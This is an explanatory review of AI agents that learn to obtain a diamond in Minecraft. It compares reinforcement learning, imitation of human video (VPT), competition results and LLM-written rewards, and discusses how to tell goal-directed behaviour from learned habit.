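# Minecraft agents and what pretraining and reinforcement learning each contribute to goal-directed behaviour

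## Why getting a diamond in Minecraft became a test for learning agents

Minecraft is a video game in which a player explores a three-dimensional world of one-metre blocks, breaks blocks to collect materials, and turns the materials into tools. Since 2019, artificial intelligence researchers have used the task of getting a diamond to test very different ways of building agents, which are programs that receive observations from an environment and choose actions in it. Some agents learned by trial and error from a random start. Others first copied recordings of human players, or relied on a language model whose training text covered the game at length. Because the task stayed roughly the same while the methods changed, the results provide some evidence about how much of an agent's competence comes from prior knowledge and how much from reward.

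### The chain from log to diamond

A new player starts with nothing, in a world the game has just generated at random. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining one requires an iron pickaxe, which the player can make only after making a series of simpler tools. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for twelve items, ending with the diamond.

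| Item | How a player gets it |
|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree for about three seconds |
| Plank | Craft from a log |
| Stick | Craft from planks |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks; it opens up the recipes for tools |
| Wooden pickaxe | Combine planks and sticks at a crafting table |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Combine cobblestone and sticks at a crafting table |
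| Iron ore | Mine it with the stone pickaxe |
| Furnace | Build from cobblestone at a crafting table |
| Iron ingot | Smelt iron ore in the furnace, burning coal or wood |
| Iron pickaxe | Combine three ingots and two sticks at a crafting table |
| Diamond | Mine diamond ore with the iron pickaxe |

Crafting a diamond pickaxe goes one step beyond getting a diamond, since it takes three diamonds and two sticks. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set their agent this longer task in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature, is much further on. Jeff Clune, one of Baker's co-authors, named it as an even bigger target for AI in an April 2025 Scientific American article, *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*.

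Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also paid people to play and timed them. Proficient players took a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make a crafting table. Wooden tools took 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) and stone tools 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions). Fewer than half the players made a diamond pickaxe in a 20-minute session, so the median for that is above 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions a second. Hafner and colleagues estimate that an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get the diamond itself, and Scientific American gives 20 to 30 minutes for experts, so 24,000 actions is a reasonable but rough figure for a diamond. Within ten minutes, 57% of the paid players had an iron pickaxe and only 15% had a diamond. Much of the time is spent searching, since players who have an iron pickaxe often need more than 10,000 further actions to find a diamond.

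Getting a diamond was an attractive test for several reasons. Minecraft is popular, so the web has a great deal of video of people playing it, and a series of diamond competitions from 2019 to 2021 had already given researchers shared tools. Every world is new, so memorising a route doesn't help. The task is also very hard to complete by chance. With an ordinary mouse and keyboard, collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions while facing a tree. An agent that pressed or released the attack button at random would do this with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁸.

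The fastest way to get one item in the chain can also make the next one harder to get. Baker and colleagues point out that the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves behind the crafting table, which is also needed to make the stone pickaxe.

### How the agents learn

Each agent has a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Methods differ mainly in where the policy comes from.

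Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The agent is usually trained to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Hafner and colleagues used γ = 0.997. At that value, a reward 970 actions away, the human distance to a crafting table, counts for about 5% of its full value, and a reward 24,000 actions away counts for less than one part in 10³¹. The diamond therefore has almost no effect on what the agent learns to do at the start of a game.

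This is one reason the details of the reward matter so much. Hafner et al. and Baker et al. both used milestone rewards, which reward the agent for each intermediate item on the way to the diamond, so that it always has something nearer to learn from. Reinforcement learning "from scratch" means starting from a randomly initialised network and using no human demonstrations, though a person still has to write the list of milestones.

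Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action a human took in the same situation. Training minimises −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), summed over a recording, where π is the probability the policy gives to the human's action aₜ after the observations so far. The formula contains no reward, and the resulting policy tends to do what the recorded players did next, whatever their goals were. Online video shows the screen but not the key presses, so Baker and colleagues first trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action from the frames before and after it, and used its output as labels.

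A prior is the knowledge and tendencies an agent has before it trains on the task, whether from video, demonstrations or text. Priors matter a great deal when rewards are rare, because a policy that already tends to keep hitting trees will soon earn its first reward, while a random one may never earn any. Later training can erase useful tendencies before they lead to rewards. One remedy is a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those of a reference policy, such as the one produced by imitation.

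A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the observation and reward that follow each of the agent's actions. Reinforcement learning can then run on sequences that the world model generates instead of on the game, which is called imagination training. Some systems with language models divide the work between a slow planner that chooses the next subgoal and a fast controller that turns the subgoal into key presses and mouse movements.

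### How the agents act

How hard it is for an agent to get a diamond depends heavily on how it connects to the game. Through the native interface, the one humans use, an agent receives screen pixels and sends mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second. To craft an item, it has to open a menu and drag ingredients into the correct slots.

A simplified action set replaces some of the native interface's controls with ready-made moves. In the version of the game that Hafner and colleagues used, the agent crafts items with an abstract action instead of operating a menu. Blocks break more easily, because a policy that samples its actions at random has trouble holding a key down. The agent also receives an exact count of everything it is carrying, which a player on the native interface has to read off the screen.

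Acting through program commands removes still more of the work. In Voyager, a 2023 agent, a language model writes code that controls the player through high-level commands from Mineflayer, an open-source library. The model has to decide what to do and write a correct program for it, but it doesn't have to learn to control a mouse.

### An imperfect natural experiment

The history of diamond agents somewhat resembles a natural experiment, in which researchers compare outcomes for similar cases that were exposed to different conditions by circumstances outside the researchers' control. Several teams worked on the same task, each with a different mixture of prior knowledge and reward.

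We can learn little about the value of human video by comparing success rates between Baker and colleagues' project and Hafner and colleagues' project, because the teams changed a lot besides the method. Baker and colleagues used the native interface, gave their agent ten minutes, let it continue after dying, and aimed at the diamond pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues used a simplified action set, allowed 30 minutes, ended the game at death, and aimed at the diamond. Pretraining the VPT model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors, while each agent that Hafner and colleagues trained took about nine days on a single, newer one.

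Comparisons within one project are much better evidence than comparisons between teams. Baker and colleagues, for instance, ran reinforcement learning from both a random network and a network pretrained on video, with the same interface, item rewards and time limit. Where such comparisons exist, conclusions should rest mainly on them, and comparisons between teams are better treated as suggestive.

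### What would count as pursuing a diamond

An agent can obtain a diamond without pursuing one in any meaningful sense. Here, behaviour is goal-directed if it persists towards an outcome, recovers from setbacks, and changes its means when conditions change. All three signs are observable from outside the agent, and similar ones appear in the literature on goals in animals and machines.

Persistence in Minecraft would mean continuing to dig for a diamond through thousands of actions that earn no reward. Psychologists test persistence in people by measuring how long they keep trying to solve puzzles such as unsolvable anagrams. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test, counting how often a model re-measured a block when each extra measurement helped less. The paper also found that language models sometimes get stuck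 in a loop and repeat the same output, which looks like persistence in such tests but is closer to habit. A Minecraft agent that keeps digging because digging usually follows digging would have the same problem.

Recovery from a setback is harder to produce without a goal, though not impossible. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of blocks, made it fall partway through, and recorded whether the models tried again. *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes a related idea from biology, that goal-directed systems make compensating changes to correct the effects of a disturbance. Minecraft has such a disturbance built in, since a player who dies drops everything and, under the VPT rules, reappears near the original starting point in the same world. An agent that then works back up the chain has recovered. But a policy that simply chops the nearest tree whenever it is carrying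 nothing would do much the same, so it matters whether the agent goes back for its dropped tools or otherwise uses what it had already done.

Finding new means to the same goal is probably the most informative sign of goal-directedness. *Mind Everywhere*, a framework for goal-directedness in biology, lists "diversity" among its criteria and gives the example of an organism that can cool itself by sweating, panting or sitting in the shade. The Minecraft equivalent is a player who has left the crafting table behind and either walks back to it or builds another. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions had different effects. For trained networks, the timing of the adaptation matters. Reinforcement learning is designed to adapt a policy over many thousands of games, so if a finished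 policy changes its approach within a single game, that is stronger evidence that the policy itself is goal-directed.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how well a proposed goal predicts its behaviour. For a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, they construct a range of model mice, from random to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. The score is the accuracy of the model that best predicts the real mouse, minus the accuracy of a coin toss, both measured in natural log probability. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and a perfect mouse scores 0.69. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, and in a small grid world the score of an optimal policy fell as the target got easier to hit. By this reasoning, a long, difficult task like getting a diamond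 is a good place to look for goal-directed behaviour. However, MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, so the score may be hard to compute for Minecraft.

Everitt and colleagues add a correction for ability when measuring goal-directedness. Their score is (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent's abilities allow − random performance), and they estimate those abilities by testing each subtask separately. The models they tested, from early 2025 and before, measured a block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In Minecraft, the correction is mostly useful as a reminder that failure may not show a lack of persistence. An agent that never smelts iron may be persistent but unable to operate a furnace.

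Behaviour alone does not establish that an agent represents a goal, meaning that it has some internal state that stands for the diamond and guides its choices. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to find its way to a target square. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, which suggests that objects resembling subgoals can attract an agent even when they serve no purpose. The team also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the target, along with plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of a represented goal than success in the maze, although the network may not use the information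 that a probe can read.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can be objective. One of their objections is that any behaviour that fits one goal also fits slightly broader or narrower ones. This problem is acute in the diamond task because the items come in nearly the same order in every game, so an agent trying to get a diamond would behave almost identically to one trying to get the next item on the list.

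I think experiments could partly settle whether an agent is pursuing the diamond or following a learned routine, because MacDermott and colleagues suggest that real goals should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change and spurious ones should not. A simple test would be to give the agent an iron pickaxe at the start. If it heads underground, the diamond better explains its behaviour; if it goes to chop a tree, the routine does. Even then, an agent that had never started a game with a pickaxe might chop the tree only because the situation was unfamiliar.

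## Reinforcement learning from a random start

An agent that starts reinforcement learning from a random network has to find its first reward by chance. With Minecraft's native interface, this is so unlikely that the agent barely learns. Researchers have made reinforcement learning work from a random start, but mostly by building human knowledge into the actions or the rewards.

### The odds of collecting one log

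Collecting a log takes 60 attacks in a row. If an agent attacks with probability p at every step, independently of its earlier actions, the probability that 60 given steps are all attacks is p⁶⁰. With p = 1/2, this is the one-in-10¹⁸ chance mentioned earlier. The average wait for a run of 60 is then 2⁶¹ − 2 actions, or more than three billion years at 20 actions a second, even if the agent faces a tree the whole time.

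The chance of success is very sensitive to p. An agent that attacks 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9⁶⁰, about 0.2%, and one that attacks 95% of the time succeeds almost 5% of the time. An agent could learn a crude tendency to keep hitting whatever is in front of it by watching people play, and even that would improve its odds by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ over an agent that attacks half the time. Changing the interface can also raise the odds greatly. If every choice lasts for four steps, an agent that attacks half the time needs to choose attack only 15 times in a row, and its chance of success rises to about one in 33,000.

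A randomly initialised network does not choose actions exactly as a coin flip would, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Baker and colleagues ran the experiment on the native interface, with milestone rewards. Their reinforcement learning runs lasted up to about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or 14 billion frames, equivalent to 22 years of play. The agent that started from random earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, while agents pretrained on human video got much further with the same rewards.

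The agent trained from a random start learned to pick up an occasional stick by breaking leaves. This is easier than breaking a log, and sticks were rewarded, but a wooden pickaxe also needs planks, which come only from logs. The agent failed because even the first milestone was almost out of reach. The distance to the diamond doesn't explain the failure, since the agent was rewarded for milestones all along the route.

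### The MineRL competitions

The MineRL competitions of 2019 to 2021 tested how far agents could get with an easier interface but very little practice. Agents saw a 64 × 64 pixel image and an exact list of what they were carrying, and could craft or smelt an item with a single action. Points rose from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond, and each item counted once per game. An agent that always stopped after making sticks would score 7, one that always made the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond would score 547, and a perfect agent would score 1,571.

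In the main contest, each entry could train on only 8 million game steps, about 110 hours of play. The organisers retrained the finalists' code in a version of the game with altered graphics, so that nobody could win by using huge amounts of computing power or submitting an already trained agent.

| Contest | Main limits | Best valid score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 million steps, six days on one machine | 61.61 | None |
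| 2020 | 8 million steps, four days on one graphics processor, disguised actions | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research track | As in 2020 | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, intro track | No limit on training or hand-coding | 645.55 | 21 in 100 games |

Most of the strong entries in the limited contests used recordings of human players, partly because the contests were designed to encourage this. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) proposed the contest as a way to develop methods that need less practice because they learn from demonstrations, and offered entrants more than 60 million recorded pairs of game states and human actions. The popularity of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that they were necessary, though the scores are somewhat better evidence.

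*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that seven of the top nine teams used the human data. The winner came within a step or two of obtaining the diamond. The second-placed team scored 42.41 by training entirely on recordings, with no practice in the game. The ninth-placed team used no human data and scored 7.87 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

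In 2020 the organisers made it harder for entrants to write their own knowledge of Minecraft into an agent. They turned each action and each inventory list into a string of 64 numbers with no readable meaning, but left the images clear (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). An entrant could no longer write a rule such as "if you have planks, craft a table". Among the organisers' example agents, the two that learned from demonstrations scored 2.94 and 2.39, and the two that did not scored 0.42 and 0.11. A log is worth 1 point, so the last two must have ended most games without one. The algorithms differed in other ways, but the gap is in line with the 2019 results. The team first announced as the 2020 winner, with 72.51, was later found to have broken the rules, so the highest valid score was 39.55, from a team that combined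 demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reviews all three years of the competition and attributes the rarity of diamonds partly to crucial actions that happen only once per game. To make a wooden pickaxe, for example, an agent has to craft a table, place it, face it and then choose the right crafting action. The research-track agents' success rate dropped sharply at this point. Training for 8 million steps gives an agent about 450 full-length games, so it can receive the reward for the pickaxe at most about 450 times, and far fewer if it rarely gets as far as a table. Recordings of human players include the right crafting action every time a player makes the pickaxe.

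The third-placed research team in 2021 found that pretraining on data less related to the game could also help. The team took GPT-2, a language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to predict the actions of recorded players. The model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks that started from random weights, though its final score was only 14.35. Text about the game is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the model received the inventory and actions as meaningless numbers. Training on text more likely taught the network to handle long sequences in general.

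The intro track of 2021 dropped the restrictions, and the winning team, WinOrGoHome, got 21 diamonds in 100 games with PPO. The team gave its agent 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, wrote a more detailed set of rewards, and trained for 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the research limit. The organisers mention no demonstrations in their account of the entry, so the agent seems to have learned by reinforcement learning from scratch. Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 found diamonds from scratch two years later, using a learned world model. WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 under the research rules with an agent that only imitated people.

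WinOrGoHome changed the actions, the rewards and the amount of training together, so we can't tell from its result which mattered most. The result does show that demonstrations weren't strictly necessary. The runner-up took hand-engineering further, coding everything except chopping trees, which it left to a learned policy. Its agent got a diamond in 10% of games. Crafting can be programmed with a single if-then rule, but finding and reaching a tree is harder to program.

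### One diamond in a thousand games

In about 2020, two other projects used demonstrations to train agents that found diamonds, but very rarely. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher et al., 2020) stayed within the competition's limit of 8 million steps and found a diamond in 0.1% of games. It also rewarded only the diamond, not the milestones, so the agent had to find the milestones for itself.

Align-RUDDER derives its rewards by comparing ten successful human games. It reduces each game to a sequence of events, such as changes in the inventory, and aligns the ten sequences with software that biologists use to compare proteins. Events that recur in the same order across games are probably important. A new game gets a score S for how well it matches this shared pattern so far, and the reward at each step is proportional to the change in score, S(now) − S(one step earlier). The agent therefore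 receives a reward whenever it does what successful players did next. Each stretch between milestones has its own policy, which first learns to imitate the human players and then improves through PPO.

This produced 31 subtasks, and Patil and colleagues point out that the chance of failure grows quickly over a chain of that length. With a 50% chance at each subtask, an agent would get the diamond about once in two billion games (0.5³¹ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). If the subtasks are independent, a 0.1% success rate corresponds to about 80% per subtask, and a 20% success rate to about 95%. An agent that almost never gets the diamond may therefore be fairly competent at most of the subtasks.

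Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, used human data differently. Their agent trains on a mixture of human games and its own, and the human share gradually shrinks so that players' mistakes and habits stop limiting it. Patil and colleagues put the diamond rate of a version of this agent at 0.0667%, or one in 1,500 games, with no limit on training steps. Both projects used simplified actions. Demonstrations alone didn't make the task easy. WinOrGoHome's agent, with far more practice and well-chosen actions, did about 200 times better than Patil's.

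### Practising what the agent is just learning

If a random agent can reach only the easiest items, it can practise those first and move on to harder ones as it improves. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI did this with 107 Minecraft items, from dirt to diamond armour, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021). The agent was given an item to get and received a reward of 1 if it succeeded within five minutes.

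The team chose which items to practise by learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate on an item was changing. A low success rate is a poor guide, because some items are rare no matter how well the agent plays. In a world with no jungle nearby, for instance, the agent can't get jungle wood. For each item, the program keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that responds quickly to recent results (p_fast) and one that lags behind (p_slow). Learning progress is

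LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

The function f gives more weight to items the agent has only begun to master. A rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. The agent then spent about 90% of its practice on the roughly one-fifth of items with the most progress.

The agent also received a bonus for picking up items other than the one requested. Kanitscheider and colleagues added these components one at a time and counted the items the agent could get on request more than 5% of the time.

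| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Items chosen at random, no bonus | 17 |
| Items chosen at random, bonus for every item | 43 |
| Items chosen at random, bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| Items chosen by learning progress, bonus only for items not yet learned | 82 |

The interface was the same throughout, so the differences come from the rewards and the choice of practice tasks. The team ran each method only once because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but it reported little variation between runs.

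The absolute value in the formula matters too, because it counts declines as well as gains. When the team counted only gains, the agent learned 79 items but kept losing many of them. For example, practising on saplings kept it above ground, where it got better at other surface items and so practised those as well, until it had almost forgotten how to mine. When declines also counted, the agent went back to practising a skill as soon as it started getting worse at it.

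This agent's odds were better than (1/2)⁶⁰ because each choice lasted four game steps, and a special "channel attack" action kept attacking for a fixed time that depended on the tool in hand. Blocks were as hard as usual, but one choice could replace a long run of attacks. The agent also had single actions for crafting, equipping and placing items. Even with this help, it learned only 17 items when it practised at random without a bonus, all of which it could get on the surface.

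The best version obtained diamonds. It learned all the surface and stone items, most of the iron ones and "a few diamond items", which require diamonds to make. These successes are not comparable with the competition's, because the agent had a 50% chance of starting each new game with everything it was carrying at the end of the last one. It may have begun some attempts at a diamond already holding an iron pickaxe.

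### Rewards written by a language model

People chose the rewards in all of this work, except for the milestones that Patil's method extracted from human games. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to choose the rewards. It used Craftium, an open-source platform that resembles Minecraft, and a short version of the task in which the agent gathers wood, stone, iron and then a diamond.

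GPT-4o wrote a reward machine, which is a list of stages with a rule for moving from each stage to the next and a reward for doing so. Getting wood moves the agent from the first stage to the second, getting stone moves it to the third, and so on, with larger rewards for later items. The agent can't return to an earlier stage, so it can't earn more by collecting the same item again. GPT-4o also wrote the code that detects these events, and for Craftium nobody had to correct its work.

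PPO with a reward only for the diamond made almost no progress in 10 million steps. With the reward machine, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence from the same kind of random start and with the same settings. The discount factor of 0.99 helps explain the difference, because a diamond 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.004% of its value, while a piece of wood might be only a short walk away.

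This comparison nearly isolates the effect of intermediate rewards, but the successful agent also received, at every step, a numerical encoding of a sentence describing its current subgoal. Creus Castanver and colleagues tested the rewards and descriptions separately only in a simple grid world, where one agent had to learn up to ten tasks. Descriptions alone gave a weak benefit that faded as tasks were added. Rewards alone allowed the agent to learn, and the two together worked best. The rewards probably explain most of the agent's success in Craftium as well, especially as it had only one task to learn, but the Craftium experiment doesn't establish this.

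Unlike PPO in Craftium, Baker and colleagues' random agent failed despite having intermediate rewards, probably because its first reward was harder to earn. Intermediate rewards can guide an agent once it can earn the first one by accident. PPO could learn from the reward for wood in Craftium only if its early, nearly random behaviour sometimes collected wood, which almost never happens on Minecraft's native interface.

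The Craftium agent's policy started with no knowledge of the game, but its training drew on GPT-4o's knowledge that wood comes before stone and stone before iron. The policy learned through PPO which movements would get each material. The agent did not need to keep track of the diamond as its final goal, because the reward machine tracked its progress and supplied the next subgoal. Its success is therefore better evidence that it could follow a sequence of subgoals than that it was pursuing a diamond.

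## VPT before reinforcement learning: did imitation pass on human goals or only human actions?

Before any reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues' Video PreTraining (VPT) policy had learned to play Minecraft only by predicting what human players did next, so any goals it had must have come from imitation. It picked up many human skills, including some that agents trained by reinforcement learning from a random start had failed to learn, but it rarely combined them for long. The evidence mostly fits a policy that does what players usually did next, based on the last few seconds of play, and there is less evidence that it keeps pursuing a goal.

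### From web video to a policy

To label web video with actions, Baker and colleagues first paid contractors to play a modified copy of the game that logged every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train the inverse dynamics model, which takes in 128 frames (6.4 seconds of play) at a time and predicts the action at each frame. On recordings not used in training, the model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

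The team then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter trained on 8,800 hand-sorted images removed segments that came from other game modes or showed channel logos or players' faces, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video with actions, and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned by behavioural cloning to predict each label from the frames up to that moment.

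The labelling required surprisingly little paid gameplay. In a smaller experiment, cloned policies began to craft items once the inverse dynamics model had trained on 10 hours of recordings. They improved little beyond 100 hours of recordings, which would have cost about $2,000.

The pipeline works because a past action is much easier to infer than a future one. Suppose a player carrying three logs is standing at a tree. If the next frame shows an open inventory, the player pressed the inventory key, whatever the reason. A model without that frame has to predict whether the player will open the inventory, hit the tree again or walk towards a cave, and the best prediction depends on what the player is trying to do.

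The lowest average training loss a cloned policy can reach is the conditional entropy H(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), the uncertainty left in the action given everything seen so far. For the inverse dynamics model it is H(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), where T is the last frame of the clip. Extra information never increases entropy on average, so the second value can't be larger than the first. If three actions are equally likely given the past, and the next frame shows which one the player took, the two values are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0. Players also follow different plans under the same game rules. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same contractor data, the inverse dynamics model was about 100 times as data-efficient.

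### What the imitator did unprompted

The cloned policy played 2,500 games of 60 minutes each, with no reward and no instructions. It chopped trees, made planks from the logs and occasionally made a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, ate berries, killed zombies, took items from village chests, and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath itself.

The policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per game, against 5.44 for the human contractors, so at least four games in five ended without one. It obtained no items further up the item chain.

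Baker and colleagues then continued behavioural cloning on two narrower sets of recordings: about 3,000 hours of web video showing the first five minutes in a new world, and about 420 hours of play by contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house.

| Compared with the original policy | After early-game video | After house building |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
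| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New items | None | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

The house-building result depended heavily on what the contractors happened to do. They were trying to build a house, but many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, and the policy learned to do the same. It made stone tools only if it had first trained on the full 70,000 hours of web video, so pretraining had taught it something that it didn't show until it was fine-tuned on the contractors' play.

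The number of crafting tables the policy made looks more like the result of habit than purpose. If the 213-fold increase is from the same 0.19 tables an hour, the policy made about 40 an hour, over seven times the contractors' usual rate. One key combination crafts as many copies as the materials allow, so pressing it by accident a few times may explain part of the excess. Still, a player who wants a table to make tools has little reason to make dozens.

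Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, retested the early-game version of VPT in 1,000 one-hour games. It made sticks in 53% of them. It also obtained a little stone, iron ore and some iron ingots, but only through accidents such as exploding monsters and finds in treasure chests, so counting items alone would overstate its progress towards a diamond. Newer cloned policies, trained directly on the contractors' recordings, got further.

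### Why prediction might require goals

A policy that predicted players perfectly would have to take their aims into account. Write h for the frames so far and g for the player's goal. The best possible prediction is then

p(a | h) = Σ_g p(g | h) p(a | h, g),

an average over the goals the player might have, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose half the players are building a house and half are heading for a mine. The builders chop another log with probability 0.9 and the miners with probability 0.3, so a policy trained to imitate both groups should predict a chop with probability 0.6. If the policy does chop, its own history looks more like a builder's. The probability that the player is a builder rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of another chop rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A policy that acts on its own predictions would therefore tend to settle into one role and behave as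 though it had adopted a goal, so imitation could pass on something like human aims.

Alternatively, the policy may store many local habits, such as continuing to hit a trunk that fills the screen or opening the crafting menu when there are logs in the inventory. These habits predict players' actions well most of the time, so training could easily produce them without any model of what the player wants. They can also reflect human foresight. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human play generally takes long-term goals into account, for example by not leaving behind a crafting table that the player will need later. A policy that picks up its table because players usually do so benefits from their planning without doing any itself.

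Baker and colleagues found mixed evidence that policies that predict better also play better, as might be expected if better prediction comes from better models of players' aims. Of the three policy sizes they compared, the smallest, with 71 million parameters, was the worst at predicting web video but the best at playing the game unprompted, and even made a few wooden tools. After further cloning on house building, the order reversed and the largest policy played best. The team suspects that the larger policies had adapted too closely to the look of web video, which differs slightly from the game they were tested in. If so, their poor play is weak evidence of whether they had modelled players' aims.

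The two explanations predict different behaviour in unusual scenes. Suppose the agent starts with logs in its inventory. An agent trying to make a crafting table should use them, while one repeating the usual opening should go and chop a tree. If a trunk never breaks, an agent that wants wood should eventually try another tree, while one that hits trunks out of habit should keep hitting the same one.

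After a death, too, an agent with an aim should go back for its tools, while a habitual one should just start the opening again. But VPT would struggle to recover its tools even with an aim, because the policy can attend directly to only the last 128 frames and the place where it died soon drops out of memory. The same limit weakens the argument from prediction, because the probability in the example falls back from 0.75 to 0.5 once the evidence that the player is a builder has left both the memory and the screen.

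### Memory, spare logs and the villager under the leaves

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest look at how VPT makes decisions. It studied a version with about 250 million parameters that had already been fine-tuned with rewards for the diamond pickaxe, so its findings are only indirect evidence about the version trained only by imitation. The difference may be important, since *GROOT* (2023) ranked the imitation-only version above the reward-trained one on a range of Minecraft tasks, apparently because it explored more.

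VPT's network gives each frame in its memory a weight that determines how much the frame contributes to the current decision. Jucys and colleagues found that the heaviest weights fell on the last three or four frames and on a few older "key-frames", such as one where a cobblestone block had just broken or one with the message that announces a stone pickaxe. They suggest that the recent frames describe what is happening now and the key-frames show which part of the task the agent has reached, but they call this speculative.

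When the team removed the agent's memory entirely, leaving it only the current frame, it barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. This rules out the simplest kind of habit, in which each picture triggers one action. With its memory intact, the agent also coped when its items were visible only with the inventory menu open, so it wasn't just reading the bar at the bottom of the screen. But it had only about six seconds of memory for a task that took three to ten minutes. That fits a chain of short habits better than an aim carried from start to finish, although an aim built into the network's weights would not need memory.

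In another test, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of each game. In most games, it crafted with the logs and carried on. In the first, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find trees to chop, as if following a fixed routine, but the team needed over 500 more games to see this again. Skipping the unnecessary chopping is a modest sign of goal-directedness, though a habit of crafting whenever there are logs in the inventory would have the same effect.

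The team also started the agent with an iron pickaxe and put a tree and a block of diamond ore in front of it. The reward for the diamond was about 20 times the reward for a log. The agent went for the tree in one game and the diamond in the other, but two games are far too few to draw a conclusion.

Jucys and colleagues replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager, a peaceful computer-controlled character, dressed in brown and held still under the leaves by invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of games, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers who were standing under leaves, but stopped when they ran away.

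The agent's attack on the villager seems more likely to be a perceptual error than a case of goal misgeneralisation, which is how Jucys and colleagues describe it. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation, whereas this agent may have been after wood, as intended, and mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. In one game it opened its inventory after attacking the villager, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although the inventory was empty. The team's images of the network's internal responses showed no clear boundary between villager and tree. They compare the mistake to that of male Australian jewel beetles, which take brown beer bottles for females. That comparison also suggests a perceptual error, because the beetles are presumably still looking for females.

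The network seemed to detect some difference between the villager and a real tree. When it faces a real tree, it gives attacking a probability above 99.99%. In a preliminary test, the team let the agent attack only when that probability was at least 99%. The agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it then got stuck trying to dig through grass, so the threshold also stopped it from completing the task.

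Even if the agent attacked a villager because it mistook it for a tree trunk, this doesn't show that the agent had the goal of getting wood. Habit explains the attack equally well, since players in the videos hit brown things under leaves and then check their inventories. The agent's behaviour after the hits yield no wood is more informative. In one recording, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the real logs above. It may have given up on the villager, but players also look up after breaking the lowest log of a tree. A normal-looking tree that never breaks would be a better test, because the agent would have nothing to misidentify.

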